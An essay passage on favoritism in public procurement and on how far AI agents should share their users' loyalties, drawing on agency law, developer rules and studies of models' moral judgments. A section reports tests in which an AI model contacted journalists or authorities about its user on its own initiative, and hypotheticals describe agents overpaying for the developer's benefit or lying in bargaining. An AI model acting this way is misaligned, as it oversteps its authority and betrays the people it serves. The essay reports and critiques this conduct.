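Their finding about résumés resembles particularism in Parsons's sense, because an applicant's result depends on his relation to the judge. This favoritism doesn't require the model to feel loyalty or affection. If a government used one model to score every tender, a supplier who learned which model it was could use it to write his bid, and a small firm that wrote its own bid would lose out without knowing why.

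### Where favoritism goes next

Officials who can no longer choose who wins a contract may still choose the procedure for awarding it. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied Czech rules that let officials skip open competition for contracts below certain values. Officials priced an unusual number of contracts just under these limits, and firms with anonymous owners were more likely to win them. Automated enforcement of the limits would not have stopped this, because the contracts complied with them.

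Ministers can avoid the procedure altogether. RFE/RL's *Chinese-Led Consortium Secures No-Bid Wind Project in Bosnian Serb Entity* reports that the government of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia, used an exception in its concessions law to award a wind project worth about $938 million to a little-known consortium through direct negotiations. In Ukraine, journalists reported in January 2023 that the defense ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv shops. The ministry denied overpaying. Wartime rules had kept the contract out of public view, so the public could not check it in ProZorro's open records.

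Officials well above the clerk who processes a tender can also have power over it. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that in October 2025, Albanian prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of manipulating the tender for a €190 million road tunnel. Centralizing purchases takes power from many local officials but gives a few people at the center much more power to sell. Albania has centralized purchases before, and Euronews Albania reports that prosecutors arrested former staff of an earlier central purchasing agency.

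Automated procedures also give power to anyone who can get into the system. Nepalese police allege that a network broke into the government's procurement platform, read confidential bids and altered some of them before the official opening. Peoples' Review's *CIB uncovers coordinated hacking of public procurement system* (2026) reports that the alleged leader charged 8 to 9 million rupees a deal. Contractors could allegedly buy access without knowing him, so the scheme was closer to bribery than to helping a friend. But a programmer with the same access could alter bids for a cousin in construction without charging.

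Other favors may come after the award, when fewer people are watching. Francesco Decarolis found in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (2014) that Italian authorities got lower bids when they began giving contracts to the cheapest bidder, but later renegotiation cost them at least half the saving. Much of that loss was probably due to unreliable builders, not friendship. But Choi can safely bid low to win if he knows that Park will approve a higher price later. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare the final price with the winning bid and ask an engineer who knows neither man whether the changes were needed.

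## Whether an AI agent should share its principal's loyalties

The software that ranks Choi's bid works for a public body, but people increasingly have AI agents of their own. These programs shop, write to people, negotiate and do other tasks with little supervision. If Marta has one, it must favor her to some extent to be useful to her, but someone must decide how far it may do so at other people's expense, and whether it should favor her friends and relatives when she asks. If she deals with a man from another culture, the agent may also have to choose between her norms and his.

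The answers can come apart. An agent could bargain hard for Marta and still refuse to help her nephew into a job.

### What human agents owe

Agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, mostly concerns how far an agent must favor her principal. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that American common law requires her to act loyally for his benefit in everything connected with their relationship. She may not profit from his deals, support the other side, compete with him, or use his property or confidential information for herself or a third party. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If she finds them for $9,000, she may not charge him $10,000 and keep the difference. Because the duty is general, he doesn't have to list every way she might cheat him.

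The duty has limits. The agent doesn't have to follow unlawful instructions, she must be honest with third parties as well as with her principal, and she may act only within the authority he gave her.

An agent buying widgets for a principal owes loyalty to him, not to his family. If she pays his brother $9,500 for the widgets because she assumes he would want to help, she is being generous with money that isn't hers. If he tells her to buy from his brother, she should. She should consider his relatives' interests only as far as he wants her to. And if he is himself buying for an employer, he can't permit her to favor his brother unless he has that permission himself.

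### Loyal to the user or to the company

A human agent usually betrays her principal out of self-interest. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have self-interest. But the businesses that build and run them have interests of their own.

Suppose Marta asks for a record player at under $500. Her agent finds the same model at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai use these prices to show how an agent can follow instructions and still be disloyal. Marta got what she asked for within her budget, and may never learn that she overpaid. In another version, the agent pays more because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause the agent's developer trained it to value. Riedl and Desai think this also falls short of the loyalty required of a human agent. This second purchase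 is easier to defend if the developer tells customers about the preference beforehand, since Marta can then choose another agent or turn the preference off.

A shop's chatbot can acceptably recommend only the shop's goods, because it represents the seller and customers can see that. This favoritism becomes a problem when a customer reasonably believes that the agent works for her.

Kolt discusses several remedies that other scholars have proposed. Some would require agents to disclose conflicts of interest and keep users' information confidential. A stricter rule would presume an agent disloyal until it explains how its actions served the user. But Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately, so a plausible explanation might not be the true one.

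The law also relies on penalties that don't work on software. A court can make a dishonest human agent pay, but a program has no money to lose. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observed that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent through training and through the interfaces that connect an agent to shops and banks. This seems right about incentives, but a person or company must still compensate Marta when prevention fails, since the software can't.

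Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. They need to know who the principal is so that they can judge whether the principal will pay. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody buys the booking, the restaurant has an empty table and nobody to charge for it. A restaurant might welcome Marta's agent if the agent said it was booking for her.

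### The developers' instructions

Anthropic published the current style of its constitution for Claude, its family of models, in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its own rules, the Model Spec, several times since 2024. In the January 2026 constitution and the December 2025 Model Spec, each company ranks its own rules above everyone else's instructions. The instructions of operators, the businesses that build products on the models (OpenAI calls them developers), come next, followed in general by those of users.

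Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI also lets businesses narrow what a model will do. Riedl and Desai cite an example from the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which allows a seller's assistant to decline to discuss a competitor's product. But OpenAI forbids its models to adopt OpenAI's revenue as a goal and tells them that, by default, they should not mislead users.

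The two companies differ more over third parties. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people it doesn't work for. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI relies more on instructions and limits. Its models must not help a user do serious harm, but they should not set out to benefit humanity unless asked. A stranger who deals with Marta's agent gets some protection under either approach, but that protection depends more on the model's judgment under Anthropic's and more on whether the company foresaw his situation under OpenAI's.

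Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a general rule about a user's friends and relatives. Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could accept and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity, while OpenAI asks for consistent standards across users. A request to favor a nephew could test both aims.

### How models judge loyalty

Models may not behave as their developers intend. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate how wrong people's behavior was in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The models included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their ratings differed most from people's on loyalty. They rated disloyal acts as less wrong than people did, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Each company's more capable models tended to be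 further from the human ratings overall.

Kirgis calls these results preliminary and suggests that training models to be honest may make them value loyalty less. In one of the loyalty scenarios, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Someone can excuse the joking and still stand by a friend, and a lenient rating doesn't show that a model would betray its own user.

An older test gives little support to the idea that models are impartial by nature. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period how strongly they agreed with statements such as that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others much good. Most models agreed more strongly than ordinary people, who averaged 3.65 on a seven-point scale, but GPT-4 scored 3.64 and Claude 3 Opus 3.13.

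*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, May 2026) covers favoring relatives, among other subjects. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3) rated how acceptable various acts were on a five-point scale, in nine languages including Danish and Bengali. Three cases set personal ties against merit, each with one version that spelled out the circumstances and another that left more uncertain. The table shows the standard deviation of the average ratings across languages.

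| Case | Circumstances left uncertain | Circumstances spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| A manager hires a relative | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| An official gives a friend's company a contract | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A school admits a family friend's child | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| For comparison: a driver pays a traffic officer | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Each average in the uncertain versions came from about 120 answers. If single answers typically varied by half a point, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.05, so in two of those three cases the models gave practically the same answer in every language. But the spread for hiring a relative was four times as large in the version that spelled out the circumstances. The study's main planned comparison, between the uncertain and explicit versions of all its cases, found no statistically significant difference.

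Powdthavee suggests that moral intuitions about nepotism are stable across cultures. But the study had no human participants, and Enke's findings suggest that countries differ over jobs for relatives. The models may have learned a single answer to a question on which people disagree. A small spread in their answers shows only that they agreed, not whether they approved of the appointment or condemned it.

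*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models miss local differences by comparing 13 openly downloadable models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, with speakers of six languages who had judged moral dilemmas in their own language. On a measure of agreement where 1 means every judgment matches, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The best-performing model reasoned mainly about consequences in every language except Hindi. Hindi-speaking users are badly served whatever the cause of the gap in agreement, which may partly be the models' weaker command of Hindi.

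*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey and found that the models greatly compressed the differences between countries. The variance in their scores was 5 to 28 percent of the survey's. However, these were very small models, such as GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people now use as agents. Farid and colleagues' results are better evidence that switching languages doesn't make a model adopt the values of each language's speakers.

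### When an agent reports its principal

An agent that reads Marta's email may find evidence that she has broken the law, much as Anna found Ben's false expense claims. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes contacted journalists or the authorities on its own initiative in tests that gave it evidence of flagrant wrongdoing, access to email and other tools, and an instruction to act boldly.

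Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied the behavior more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between families of models. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or they had a clearer set of other things to do. Whether an agent reports its principal therefore depends a good deal on how it was set up, and a user can't easily predict it.

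OpenAI and Anthropic both now tell their models not to report misconduct on their own initiative. OpenAI forbids its models to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. Anthropic accepts that reporting very serious misconduct could be right in principle once an AI has tried everything else, but it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment, and it points out that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports.

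The risk of error is a strong argument against letting an AI agent decide for itself to report its principal. An agent often sees only part of the record, and someone could plant false evidence for it to find. If a model served 100 million people and wrongly reported one in 10,000, it would make 10,000 false accusations, and no human informant would be answerable for any of them. A ban on such reports means that an agent may sometimes know about a grave crime and not report it, but the agent can still refuse to help and tell its principal why. An employer can also instruct its agents to send suspicions to a compliance office.

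### Impartial agents and loyal ones

People who want AI agents to ignore personal ties can argue that a model's bias affects many decisions at once. A manager who favors her cousin harms the other applicants for one job, but if a model slightly prefers one kind of applicant, everyone who uses it may turn down the same people. This is a powerful argument against preferences that come from the model or its developer. It is weaker against an agent that follows each user's own attachments, because different users favor different people.

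Scale also matters for users' attachments, because an agent could remove much of the effort that now limits favors. Zhou had to arrange dinners and find a mutual friend before he could ask Lin for a job for his son. An agent could search all of Zhou's contacts in seconds and write to everyone who might have influence. If many people did this, those with well-placed friends would have an even greater advantage over those without them.

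Another argument against sharing a principal's loyalties is that an agent has no friends of its own. Marta's agent lacks the kind of tie to her brother that creates special obligations, whether these come from a person's projects, her relationships or the value of those she loves. The agent therefore has no reason of its own to prefer him, but that doesn't mean it should ignore Marta's reasons. An executor can give a dead man's house to the man's daughter without loving her, and would wrong them both if he gave it to someone needier.

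The main argument for agents that take account of relationships is that people delegate tasks to save time, not to change their morals. If Marta may choose her friend's shop when she buys a present herself, she should be free to do the same through an agent. As people delegate more, agents that always ignored such ties would gradually remove a kind of partiality that almost everyone accepts.

Uniform rules may also spread one culture's habits. An agent trained mainly on American ideas of propriety might warn a user in Seoul against an ordinary contribution to a colleague's wedding, or treat every New Year present in China as a bribe. This worry is reasonable, given the evidence that models' answers agree best with those of English speakers. But an agent can respect a culture without doing whatever one member of it asks. South Korea limits gifts to officials, so a user who asks for help exceeding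 those limits can't justify the request by appealing to Korean norms.

Brian Earp and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), argue that the right norms for an AI depend on its social role, such as assistant, tutor or romantic partner. They build on the finding that people judge an act by what they expect of a relationship, and extend it to AI. They also examine how AI systems' differences from humans, such as not getting tired, affect these norms. A human assistant can say she neglected a stranger because her employer needs all her time, but an AI agent could often answer the stranger politely with almost no effort. Their approach explains why a tutor should not flatter a student as a companion might. It helps less with the case of Marta's nephew, because knowing that the AI is her assistant doesn't settle what she may ask it to do.

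Whether an agent should share Marta's loyalties depends on her role as well as the agent's. On an intermediate view, an agent may show whatever partiality its principal may show in the role she is acting in. Marta may favor friends when spending her own money, but not when spending the town's. This view also suggests that her own norms govern her private affairs, the rules of an office govern official business, and dealings with a stranger need terms that both sides can accept.

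The weakness of this view is that the agent has to work out which role its principal is in. She may use the same agent for shopping and council business, and can describe a public purchase as private. People also draw the boundary between private and public in different places, as Fei Xiaotong observed of China. The agent will sometimes have to ask, and it can't detect every lie.

### Marta's four requests

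Marta makes four requests of her AI agent. She wants a record player from a friend's shop. She sits on a panel hiring for the town library and wants a ranking of the candidates with her nephew at the top. She was the passenger when a speeding friend hit a pedestrian, and she wants a statement that her friend was driving within the 20 mph limit. She also wants to sell her van to Luis, who has his own agent. The table shows what each kind of agent would do if it followed its principle without exception.

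| Request | Ignores all personal ties | Shares all of Marta's loyalties | Goes by her role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a friend | Buys the best value | Buys from the friend | Buys from the friend if the money is hers |
| Rank the nephew first | Ranks him on the criteria | Ranks him first | Ranks him on the criteria and points out the conflict |
| Draft the false statement | Refuses | Drafts it | Refuses, but helps with a true one |
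| Bargain with Luis's agent | Looks for a price fair to both | Gets the most it can, by lying if necessary | Gets the best price it can honestly |

Few people would defend either of the first two agents in this form. Someone who argues that delegation should preserve *legitimate* partiality has to explain what makes partiality legitimate, and will probably mention offices and honesty. An impartialist who assesses rules as Hooker does can accept a rule that lets everyone's agent buy from friends. Both positions then come close to the role-based view.

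Marta's friend charges $450 for a record player that another shop sells for $425. The prices match those in Riedl and Desai's example, but here the agent is loyal to Marta when it pays more, because she chose to buy from her friend. It should tell her the difference, since she may not know she is paying $25 more. If she says only "find me a record player", the agent shouldn't guess that she wants to help her friend. If the library is paying, the extra $25 comes from the town rather than from her.

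Marta is acting for the town when she ranks the candidates, who include her nephew, so an AI agent that helps her with the ranking has to serve the town's purpose too. It should apply the published criteria and suggest that she leave the decision to the rest of the panel. It may still help her nephew practice for the interview at home, provided it doesn't use anything she learned on the panel. The agent may not notice if she hides the relationship and asks for extra weight on some quality that only he has, so the town still needs its own checks.

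Friends have no privilege to lie in any of the seven legal systems compared earlier, and the pedestrian has a strong claim to the truth. Anthropic's honesty rules don't quite settle whether Claude should help Marta with a false statement, because they cover what Claude itself asserts, and the statement would be hers. Claude should refuse because it would be helping her do harm.

Her best argument is that the court is corrupt and will ruin her friend whatever he did. The agent can't check this, and anyone who wanted a false statement could say the same. A rule that made an exception for her would help many liars in honest courts. If her claim is true, refusing does her a small injustice, since she can write the sentence herself. The agent can still explain whether she has to testify, help her find a lawyer, and include every fact that helps the driver, such as that he stopped and called an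 ambulance.

Suppose Marta would sell her van for as little as $8,000 and Luis would pay up to $10,000. If Marta's agent weighed their interests equally, it might propose $9,000. An agent working only for Luis could use that impartiality to push the price down. Luis has little reason to object if Marta's agent favors her, as long as his own may do the same for him. He would have more reason to object if he had no agent, or a much less capable one.

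A seller's AI agent may keep her lowest price secret and ask for $9,800, but it may not invent another buyer. If the buyer's agent runs on the same model, neither agent may reveal its principal's limit to the other, since each holds that information in confidence.

Bargaining customs differ between cultures. If Marta's agent calls $9,500 the final price when she would take less, a buyer used to haggling will expect to keep negotiating, while one who takes the words literally may walk away. The agent can avoid misleading either buyer by saying only that Marta is asking $9,500.
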